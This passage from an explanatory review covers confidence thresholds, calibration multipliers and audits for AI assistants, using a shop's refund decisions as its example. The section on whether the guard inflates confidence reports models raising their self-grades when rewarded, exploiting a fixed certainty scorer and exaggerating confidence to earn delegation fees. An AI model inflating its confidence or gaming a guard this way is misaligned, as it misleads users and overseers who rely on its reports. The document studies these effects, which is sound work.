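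The allowance for chance is 0.15 with 128 past debates and 0.08 with 512. Even if all 512 were right and matched the new case perfectly, the lower bound would be 0.92. With these settings, a shop that required 0.95 would never issue an automatic refund. It would need about 1,200 closely similar past cases, all decided correctly.

The user sets a budget, which is the highest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. The researchers reserve 0.05 of it for failures of the bound and for information lost in the two-number summary. With a budget of 0.33, for example, the system acts when the lower bound reaches 0.72. The table shows the results on the four main question sets.

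| | Budget for wrong actions | Error rate after the last round | Share acted on | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.31 | 0.24 | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.16 | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | 0.05 | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.33 | 0.08 | 84.4% | 96.4% |

The system was much more accurate when it acted than the debates were overall. It used only 9% to 12% of each budget, which Wang, Xie and colleagues emphasize, but this is largely because of how they set the budgets. They chose each one on training data so that the system would use no more than 10% of it. Every budget is also larger than the error rate after the last round, so a system that always waited for that round and then acted would have stayed within it too.

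A plain threshold worked just as well. The researchers tuned a threshold on the models' average probability to let through the same share of answers, and its accuracy was within half a point of their method's on all four sets. They acknowledge this and say their aim is to turn a declared budget into a threshold before deployment, without searching for one on each task. But they tuned the budget for each task, so the experiments don't fully show that advantage.

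On the two smallest and hardest sets, the budgets rose above 0.75, which the researchers treat as a warning that the data can't support automation. They say the system defers in such cases, but on one of these sets, GPQA, it still acted on 53% of the questions and was wrong on about one in six of those.

### When a clamp defeats the threshold

If an answer's stated confidence is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ before it is compared with a threshold $T$, the answer passes when its stated confidence is at least $T/\gamma$. With a threshold of 0.90, the assistant needs to report at least 0.90 when the factor is 1, and about 0.95 when the factor is 0.95. If the factor is below 0.90, no answer can pass.

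This can make the guard switch abruptly. Suppose the assistant reports 0.95 on nearly every decision. The shop then automates almost everything while the factor is at least 0.95, but almost nothing if the factor falls to 0.94. A few errors in a row could cause the switch, even though no single decision has become more doubtful.

A floor on the factor can let bad answers through indefinitely, even when the record clearly shows the problem. Suppose the assistant reports 0.95 but is right only 60% of the time. The correct factor is 0.63, which would lower the score to 0.60. With a floor of 0.85, the score falls only to 0.81 and passes a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, a wrong answer loses four times as much value as a right one adds, so 1,000 such answers would have a net value of 600 − 1,600 = −1,000.

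A ceiling on the score can cause the opposite failure. If the software limits scores to 0.90 and the threshold is 0.95, no answer can pass, and staff must review every case even though the shop is paying for an assistant. If the ceiling and threshold are both 0.90, answers at the ceiling pass when the code requires "at least 0.90", but no answer passes when it requires "more than 0.90".

Developers can catch both faults before launch by calculating the lowest and highest scores the correction can produce from the confidence values their model reports. A threshold outside that range makes the same decision every time. Developers should also repeat the calculation with the factor at its floor, to see whether the model's most confident answers would pass no matter how poor its record became.

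### Signals from an agent's whole run

A guard can use token probabilities instead of stated confidence. The method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* does this to score an agent's whole run. It reduces the probabilities to 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the number of steps. It then passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to estimate the probability of success. The version below keeps only the most useful features.

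| | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: whole run | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the whole-run score better separated successful runs from failed ones, so a guard could automate more tasks with the same number of errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all the improvement was in calibration. Lower scores would stop the guard from passing most of the failures but would do little to help it find the successes.

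Part of the gain comes from training on runs with known outcomes, since the stated confidence in this comparison had no such training. Temperature scaling also uses known outcomes, and it cut the ECE of the last step's token probability on GPQA from 0.424 to 0.139 but left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.61. The whole-run features therefore matter most for ranking runs.

### Thresholds in products

Several companies document products that use such thresholds. Fullview sells a customer-support assistant, and Layerup's *Confidence Engine* describes an agent that assesses insurance applications. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check on answers from other models, and Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a plugin that looks for faults in proposed software changes. None of this documentation gives the share of answers that were right at each score,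 so customers can't tell from it what error rate a threshold will produce.

| | Signal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fullview | User feedback, quality audits, fit with the product's scope, training material | Set by the customer; 20% to 60% recommended |
| Layerup | 100 minus penalties for missing, unreadable or conflicting evidence | Examples: 90 for a recommendation without mandatory review, below 75 for a senior underwriter |
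| AWS | Whether the answer follows from a supplied source and addresses the question | Set by the customer, from 0 to 0.99 |
| Anthropic | Confidence score from 0 to 100 for each reported fault | 80 by default |

Fullview calls its score the agent's "self-estimated probability" of giving a complete and correct answer on a topic. But the inputs it lists are mostly evidence from outside the agent, and it keeps the formula private. Customer feedback is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain.

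The recommended range would be surprisingly low if the score were a calibrated probability. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.60 makes sense when the harm from a wrong answer is one and a half times the benefit of a right one, and a threshold of 0.20 when the harm is only a quarter of the benefit. But Fullview says that negative feedback lowers the score quickly. If positive feedback raises it more slowly, the score will tend to be lower than the true success rate, as Armstrong's analysis of unequal learning rates showed. A low threshold could then be reasonable, but the customer would have to test it.

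Layerup says its score is "never a direct LLM opinion about how confident it feels." In its example, the score drops 22 points because an applicant's tax return and employer's letter give different incomes, and another 11 because a signature page is poorly scanned. The model's opinion still has some influence, because hedging in its reasoning also lowers the score. If a crucial fact is missing, the case goes to a senior underwriter whatever the score.

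This design makes each score easy to audit, since the record shows which document caused each penalty. Layerup also tests new rules for consistency before they go live. By default, the average score on a set of past cases must stay within three points of its earlier value. The same tests compare the agent's recommendations with past outcomes, but scores can be consistent and still too high. A score of 90 means the software found few problems in the evidence, not that the recommendation has a 90% chance of being right.

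Amazon's check scores each answer on grounding (whether it follows from the source) and on relevance to the question. It blocks an answer if either score is below its threshold. It doesn't allow a threshold of 1, because that would block everything. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversational uses of its newer version. The older version can give the same answer a different score, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data if they switch.

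For the online shop, a grounding score would catch an assistant that invented a returns policy, but not one that correctly applied last year's policy from a source document nobody had updated. A grounding score therefore can't replace a check on whether the final decision was right.

Anthropic's plugin runs five reviewers over a proposed change, scores each fault they report, and posts only those that reach the threshold. Anthropic also offers a managed service that checks suspected faults against how the code behaves. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers largely agree with the service's findings. Their agreement is encouraging for the findings they saw, but it doesn't show how often a fault that the plugin scores at 80 is real.

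Holding back a suspected fault also differs from holding back a refund, because the plugin drops the finding and doesn't pass it to a person. If the fault is real and nobody else notices it, the filter has a cost too. Let $m$ be the cost of missing a real fault. Posting is then worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{\ell}{b+m+\ell}$$

If a useful comment scores 1, a false alarm scores -4 and a missed fault scores 0, the threshold is 0.80. If a missed fault scores -15 instead, the threshold falls to 0.20. A team that uses the plugin to reduce noise might keep the default, but a team that relies on it to find security faults should probably set the threshold much lower.

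## Can the guard itself inflate confidence?

A guard that uses past results to correct confidence can push it too high. This can happen when the work gets harder, when the guard sees an unrepresentative share of the outcomes, or when a model learns to aim for the threshold. Armstrong measured large calibration errors after the workload changed and when feedback was incomplete. The evidence that models aim for a threshold comes from training experiments and a simulated game, not from guards in use.

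### A factor learned on easy work

Suppose the shop's assistant has spent months on simple refund requests, getting 95% right with a mean confidence of 0.80. Its calibration multiplier is 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19. The shop then starts selling abroad, and the assistant gets only half of the new customs disputes right but still reports 0.80. The multiplier raises that to 0.95, so the guard increases the assistant's overconfidence from 30 points to 45. The corrected score now passes the shop's threshold of 0.90, which the raw score would have failed.

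The factor comes down as the shop checks the new decisions. With MARGIN's learning rate of 0.04, the expected accuracy estimate after $n$ checked outcomes is

$$\hat a_n=0.50+0.45\times 0.96^{\,n}$$

Mean confidence stays at 0.80, so the corrected score for a stated 0.80 equals this estimate.

| Checked outcomes since the change | Factor | Corrected score for 0.80 | Score with the factor capped at 1 |
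|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 37 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The score falls below 0.90 after three checked outcomes and reaches 0.60 after 37. If the shop checks only one decision in 20, the score takes 60 decisions to fall below 0.90, and about 30 of those decisions are wrong.

Capping the factor at 1 prevents the guard from raising the model's confidence. The assistant is still 30 points overconfident at first, but none of its customs decisions pass the threshold.

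The cap costs the shop money on easy requests. Decisions that are right 95% of the time stay at a score of 0.80, and staff have to review all of them. At the shop's prices, a right automated decision saves $4 and a wrong one loses $36, so automating these decisions would gain $2 each on average. The cap therefore costs the shop $2,000 for every 1,000 easy requests. Automating a customs decision that is right half the time loses $16 on average, which cancels the gain from eight easy ones. The cap saves money overall if more than one in nine of the decisions it blocks are hard ones like this.

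Michael and colleagues found that models' confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, which makes this problem more likely. On the easiest version of their life-expectancy test, where the models were underconfident, the guard would multiply confidence by 1.14. Using the same factor on the hardest version would raise mean confidence from 34% to 39%, although the true probability was under 10%. This calculation uses the study's averages, and nobody ran a guard on the test.

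### MARGIN after a change of workload

Armstrong tested how a guard performs when it carries its record from one kind of work to another. Nine cloud models worked through one set of problems, and MARGIN and five simpler corrections learned from every result. The models then moved to a different set, and each correction kept its record and continued learning. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the second set.

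| | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | Science to business questions | School to competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| MARGIN | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Decayed histogram | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Histogram, last 200 answers | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| One factor per model, last 200 answers | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
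| Past accuracy, last 200 answers | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

MARGIN was clearly better than all five alternatives after both changes to harder coding problems. On the business questions, it beat four of them, and the comparison with online Platt scaling was inconclusive. On competition mathematics, only the comparison with online Platt scaling favored MARGIN, and its 95% interval barely excluded zero. Armstrong did not correct for the number of comparisons, so that result is weak evidence.

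Two further tests applied stricter checks to the programs the models had already written. All ten comparisons with the alternatives were inconclusive.

Every correction had a lower ECE than raw confidence after every change, so in these tests the guard never did more harm than good overall. But an outdated record can make a correction much worse. The single factor per model had an ECE about 0.08 lower than MARGIN's when the nine models started BigCodeBench with no record, but 0.28 higher after learning on HumanEval, because its window of 200 answers was full of easy successes. A model that arrived with 200 easy results would still have 56 of them in the window after all 144 hard problems.

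A faster learning rate helps when the work changes a lot. After the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, MARGIN's ECE was 0.47 with a rate of 0.005, 0.13 with 0.04 and 0.10 with 0.08. When only the tests became stricter, doubling the rate from 0.04 to 0.08 worsened ECE on HumanEval from 0.036 to 0.049. A guard that learns faster from failures than from successes would bring the customs scores down sooner, but the same trade-off applies. With the stricter MBPP tests, learning four times faster from failures raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.27.

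All these changes were abrupt. The experiments don't cover work that gets harder gradually or moves back and forth between easy and hard.

### Learning only from the chosen answers

A service that asks several models may check only the answer it uses. To simulate this, Armstrong gave each correction full results on the first set of problems, but on the second set gave it only the result for the model with the highest corrected score.

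MARGIN's ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.46 when the tasks changed from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, and from 0.12 to 0.42 when they changed from MBPP to BigCodeBench. These increases of 30 to 34 percentage points varied slightly with the order in which the software processed the results. The alternatives did no better, with ECEs from 0.49 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 for raw confidence. On the business questions and competition mathematics, MARGIN's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. It did not clearly change under the stricter tests, where the old record was still a fair guide.

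The likely reason is that old successes stay on the record of any model the software doesn't choose. Suppose all nine models start with a corrected score of 0.95 but solve only 20% of the new problems. The chosen model fails, its score drops to 0.91, and the software switches to one that still has 0.95. It keeps choosing whichever model it has checked least. If the 144 problems were shared equally, each model would get 16 checked outcomes, after which the old record would still have 52% of the weight. With full feedback, each model gets up to 144 outcomes, and the old record has almost no weight.

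Choosing the highest score can inflate confidence even when the work stays the same, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose nine models are each correct 60% of the time and always report 0.90. MARGIN's estimate for each one has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the variations are independent, the highest of the nine scores will average about 0.70. The chosen answer would usually pass a threshold of 0.65, although no model is that accurate.

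A shop with only one assistant has a version of this problem too. Suppose the assistant is right on 85% of its decisions and reports an average confidence of 0.90. Two thirds of its errors are undeserved refunds and the rest are wrongful refusals, but customers report only the refusals, so the shop's records show an accuracy of 95%. The factor becomes 1.06 instead of 0.94, and the guard raises 0.90 to 0.95 when it should lower it to 0.85. More data of the same kind won't correct this. No experiment here measures the effect, but it follows from how the multiplier works.

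### Auditing a running guard

Armstrong mentions some possible remedies for selective feedback but tested none of them. The software could sometimes use a model that doesn't have the highest score (exploration), periodically check the answers it didn't use, or statistically adjust its estimates for how it chose answers.

Checking one extra model at random on each problem would give every model about 16 more outcomes in the example above, cutting the weight of the old record from 52% to 27%. That is a large improvement for one additional check per problem, compared with eight for full feedback, but the remaining lag would still be noticeable.

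The shop's simplest remedy is a random audit. The software picks a fixed share of all decisions, whatever their confidence, and a careful reviewer checks whether each was right. This finds undeserved refunds that customers don't report.

If the shop checks some kinds of decision more often than others, it has to allow for that. Each checked outcome $z_i$ should count in proportion to one divided by its probability $q_i$ of being checked:

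$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_i z_i/q_i}{\sum_i 1/q_i}$$

Suppose the guard holds back 200 of 1,000 decisions, and staff check them all and find 120 right. The shop also audits 40 of the 800 automated decisions and finds 36 right. A plain average of the 240 checks gives an accuracy of 65%. Counting each audited automated decision 20 times, because the shop audited only one in 20, gives an estimate of (120 + 720) / 1,000 = 84%.

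The shop could also use audits to raise an alarm before the multiplier adjusts, such as by stopping automatic refunds whenever at least four of the last 20 audited decisions were wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, a given set of 20 audits has only a 1.6% chance of containing that many errors. The chance rises above 99% if accuracy falls to 50%, but only to 59% if accuracy falls to 80%, so smaller drops are harder to catch.

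The larger the share of decisions the shop audits, the less damage occurs before the alarm. At 50% accuracy, the shop should expect four errors in about eight audits. If it audits 5% of its decisions, those eight audits take 160 decisions and the delay costs about $2,560 when the guard lets them all through. Auditing 20% cuts this to 40 decisions and $640, but adds $600 in reviews for every 1,000 decisions. The higher rate is worthwhile if such a change happens more than about once in 3,200 decisions.

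### Rewarding a model for passing

Inflation could also start in the model, if training or selection rewards it for getting past the guard. Suppose a model gets 1 point whenever it reports confidence above 0.90 and nothing otherwise. It then does best by reporting above 0.90, whatever the chance $p$ that its answer is right. Giving the point only for right answers that pass doesn't remove this incentive, because the expected reward is $p$ for a high report and zero for a low one.

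The incentive changes if the penalty for a wrong answer that passes is large enough. The table uses a nine-point penalty, which matches a threshold of 0.90. A report below the threshold scores zero in every column.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward for a high report: 1 point for passing | 1 point for passing and being right | The same, minus 9 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | −6.00 |
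| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The penalty removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence in a doubtful answer, but it doesn't encourage reporting the exact probability, because any report on the correct side of the threshold gets the same reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that combining many such thresholds solves this. Let $w(t)$ be the weight on threshold $t$. A model that reports $c$ passes every threshold below $c$, so its rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

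$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

If the weight is positive everywhere, the model does best by reporting its true probability. With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the rewards are $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is exactly the Brier-penalized reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training against a whole range of thresholds with matching penalties is therefore a proper scoring rule, so it removes the incentive to inflate confidence that one fixed threshold without a penalty creates.

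A calibration multiplier limits what a model can gain from exaggerating, as long as the multiplier keeps updating. If an assistant that is right 70% of the time always reports 0.95, its factor settles at 0.74 and its corrected score at 0.70. But the assistant could still inflate some scores by varying its reports. Suppose it alternates between 0.67 and 1.00, both in MARGIN's top band, and is right 70% of the time on each. Its mean confidence is 0.835 and its factor 0.84, so the half of its answers reported at 1.00 get a corrected score of 0.84 and pass a threshold of 0.80. There seems to be no published experiment in which a model learned to do this or otherwise adapted to a known multiplier.

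### Training on confidence

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answer from 0 to 1. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In one version, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward depended only on the quality of the answer.

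When the grade was the reward, grades for the summaries were about 0.92 higher than measured quality. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap was about 0.55. In the Llama model, reward reached about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. Inflation was only about 0.20 on the film reviews. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can inflate its confidence and still perform the task.

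The 0.92 overstates the inflation because the experiment scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score low on that measure. The difference of 0.37 between the two versions is better evidence, because the scoring and prompts were the same in both.

Rewarding certainty doesn't always have this result. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained models without an answer key, using their own token-level certainty as the reward. This certainty measures how far the probabilities of the next token are from uniform. A three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% from training with correct answers.

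That success depended on which model measured the certainty. When a fixed copy of the original model measured it, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear when the scoring model changed along with the trained one. *Two is better than one* (2026) also used a scorer that changed with the model, yet found that training for certainty alone led to templated answers of about 100 tokens. Updating the scorer is therefore not a reliable protection. A guard that learns from checked outcomes is better protected than either scorer, because neither had evidence of whether the answers were right.

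Poorly weighted rewards can also have the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with twice the usual Brier penalty. If a model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is then $p(2p-1)$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more, as with the logarithmic score. On the hardest questions in one set, accuracy was 10%, compared with 21% when only correctness was rewarded. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it fell to almost zero. The rewards that met Tan and colleagues' conditions mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, which produced the most overconfident models.

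### When the model knows someone will discount its report

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a model facing a guard. In it, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, plays a two-round game with a simulated user. In each round, the model reports its confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate a task to it or do the work herself. The model earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She updates her opinion of the model using its reports and results, but sees a result only when she delegates.

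For each task, the prompt told the model its chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, and the model could report either number. It reported 0.85 on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 0.15, and 0.15 on fewer than 2% of the tasks where its chance was 0.85. Since the prompt supplied the true probability, this inflation can't come from a poor estimate.

In theory, honest reporting can't last in this game. A user who believes the reports attributes a failure to bad luck, so the model loses nothing by exaggerating. The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Where the best strategy was to exaggerate on every hard task, it did so on 72% of them, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

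Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of the benefit an honest model would have given her, and that knowing exactly how the model exaggerates would recover only 29% of that loss. She can't recover the rest because the same high report now comes from both easy and hard tasks. If a model gets easy tasks 80% of the time, a report of 0.85 would mean a success rate of about 76%. If it gets them 20% of the time and exaggerates equally often, the same report would mean about 36%. A calibration multiplier can adjust for those averages, but it can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones that received the same report.

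The effect carried over to real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Its mean confidence was 9.6 points above its accuracy when it was asked plainly and 19.2 points above when the prompt described the game. Among answers with a confidence of 0.90 or higher, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. A guard with that threshold would therefore have let through answers with about twice the error rate.

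The prompts strongly encouraged this behavior by describing the model as "strategic" and stating that a strategic agent's report need not match its true probability. Changing the prompt also changed how often the model exaggerated. The experiment shows what one model does when told that confidence earns it money, but it doesn't show that assistants inflate their confidence unprompted.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found much less response to incentives. The researchers let models answer or abstain, and varied the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. Models kept answering even when the penalty was high. Also telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty hardly changed their average confidence or how often they abstained. Stating the payoffs therefore doesn't always make a model behave strategically.

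### A guard the model can't see

A fixed model that never learns about the guard has no incentive to inflate its confidence, and Armstrong relies on this. The models in the MARGIN experiments keep no memory between tasks, don't receive their correction factors, and don't change. If the shop's assistant works the same way, it reports the same confidence whether the threshold is 0.50 or 0.99.

The shop can undermine this by mentioning the threshold in the prompt or giving the assistant a memory of which refunds went through. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might raise their grades to influence whether people deploy them, even if the grades don't affect training. Their experiments don't test this.

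Training on the shop's own logs is a more ordinary risk. If a developer fine-tunes the next version only on answers that passed the guard, every example has high confidence, and the model may learn to report high confidence on everything. In Cacioli's failed experiment, a similar filter spoiled the training by removing nearly all the low-confidence examples.

Choosing between models or prompts can also inflate confidence, even without any training. Suppose two assistants are both right 80% of the time, but one usually reports 0.85 and the other 0.95. At a threshold of 0.90, the second automates far more refunds, so a manager who judges them by how much work they save will pick the more overconfident one. Using a separate multiplier for each assistant eventually adjusts both scores to 0.80 and removes this advantage.

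Each new version can regain that advantage for a while, because MARGIN starts every new model with a factor of 1. The assistant that reports 0.95 would pass the threshold until the shop had checked about nine of its decisions, which would take about 180 decisions if the shop checks one in 20. Carrying over the previous version's factor avoids this, but that factor may be wrong for the new model. The shop could instead send all of a new version's decisions to staff until that version has a record, and choose between versions by the value of their audited decisions.

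## What do people do with the confidence an assistant shows?

Seeing a confidence score only slightly changes people's opinion of an answer, and people disagree about what the score means. They also infer confidence from the assistant's wording, the length and speed of its reply, and how capable they think it is. A guard that lowers the score doesn't change these cues.

### What people think a score means

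Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, all under 30, and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence alongside answers about a medicine's side effects. The users agreed that knowing the chatbot's confidence would help, but they interpreted it differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

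These interpretations can lead to different decisions. Suppose the online shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a coffee machine and that postage is free, and shows 85% confidence. She might check the policy before sending the machine back if she takes this as the chance that the answer is right, but she probably won't if she thinks the assistant has already checked. The shop could explain the number, for example by saying that about 85 in 100 answers with this score are right, as long as its records support that.

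Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. The survey covered only ratings that people request, so it doesn't show whether they would ignore one that appeared automatically.

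### A score under a single answer

In the same project, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator and some saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence in one of four forms: a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence within the answer, accompanied by source icons.

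People rated the accuracy of the assistant's answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 when the assistant expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day and starting labetalol at five times the correct dose. People had trouble spotting even serious errors, and a low-confidence warning helped only a little.

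The form of the indicator made little difference. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw labels rather than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. They also trusted it more with source icons alone than with percentages, but that comparison is uneven because the icons had no low-confidence version.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The form of the indicator no longer had a significant effect. Average trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But high confidence had made the first impression more favorable,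 so the larger fall could simply be the loss of that advantage.

First impressions can still matter a lot to a shop, because customers usually act before they find out whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions about a single screenshot, with nothing at stake. People who use an assistant every day might learn to rely on its confidence scores or to ignore them.

### Confidence in the wording

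In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge an answer when they see no confidence score. They gave questions to three models, recorded the token probability of each answer, and had the models write explanations. People then read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The table compares how well the token probabilities and the people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

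| | Token probability | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers had chosen questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People might overestimate accuracy less on everyday questions, where newer models make fewer mistakes.

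In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, people's estimates rose with the confidence expressed. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the phrase. A shop that lets its assistant write long justifications may therefore make the assistant's wrong decisions more convincing.

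### Speed and reputation

People also infer confidence from behavior alone. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people watched a human or artificial agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In most of the experiments, the agent chose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern.

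People rated agents as more confident when they chose faster. They also rated a robot as more confident than another person (54 against 46), although both performed equally well. This difference remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and described one as a human and the other as a computer algorithm. The difference was smaller when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger population, and it was not significant overall when they judged the emotion on a face.

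The researchers suspected that people expect machines to be good at certain tasks. To test this, they showed people one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time, then set both to 65%. People still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). People's impressions can therefore lag behind a change in accuracy, as a calibration multiplier does. If the shop's assistant handled simple refunds well for months, customers may still see it as confident when it starts making mistakes on customs disputes.

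In another of the experiments, people made their own choice first and could change it after receiving advice. They changed it more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. None of these agents was a chatbot, so the experiments don't show how speed combines with wording. If a reasoning model pauses for a minute and then writes a long answer, the pause might make it seem less confident and the length might make it seem more confident.

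### When the score falls but the wording stays the same

A guard corrects the score after the assistant has written its answer, so the wording of the answer stays the same. Suppose the assistant writes "You are entitled to a full refund" and reports a confidence of 0.95, which the guard lowers to 0.60. If the software uses the score only to decide where the case goes, the customer never sees it. If the shop displays "60% confident" under the answer, she sees that score next to a sentence worded as certain.

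No published experiment seems to have varied the score and the wording separately to find out which one people follow. The closest evidence comes from Warren and colleagues, who tested four confidence displays. Three left the answer's wording unchanged, so some people saw a confidence of 30% under plant advice that ended with "That's it! Easy care for a stylish plant." The fourth expressed the doubt in words. The effect of low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer words to numbers.

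Steyvers and colleagues found a much clearer effect of wording, but that doesn't show that wording affects people more than numbers do. Their participants each judged 40 answers and could compare the phrases, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer. A direct test would combine confident and hedged wording with high and low scores and measure what people do.

Until someone runs that test, the safest course is to make the wording and the score agree. Steyvers and colleagues describe a simple rule for choosing the wording. The version below uses the guard's corrected score $\tilde c$ instead of token probability:

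$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } \tilde c\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<\tilde c\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } \tilde c>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

With limits of 0.50 and 0.90, the refund that the guard scored at 0.60 would get the "somewhat sure" wording. The researchers estimated the effect of their rule by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In those judgments, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

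The benefit depends on how informative the score is. Assistant A reported the same confidence on every refund, so the rule would attach the same phrase to every decision. People also need to be able to act on the warning. Participants answered the exam questions after seeing the model's answers, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make the participants' answers more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. A warning that a refund decision is doubtful helps a customer more if she can ask for a member of staff.

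Telling the model to sound unsure can also introduce mistakes. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to express low confidence, it suggested they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible while they are joined. The shop could avoid this by adding its own fixed sentence, such as "A member of staff still needs to confirm this refund", and removing any promise from the assistant's draft.

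Software could also check for a mismatch before sending the message. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a prompt that has a model score how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, regardless of whether it is true. Sentences without hedging score close to 100. If the assistant's message scored 95 for tone and the guard's corrected score was 60, the software could hold the message for rewriting. But firm statements that there isn't enough information to answer also score high, so the software would need to exempt them.

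*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a strong correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of assertiveness and people's ratings, which is some evidence that a model can judge tone much as people do. People's ratings were only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, so how assertive an answer sounds is a poor guide to how certain the model is.

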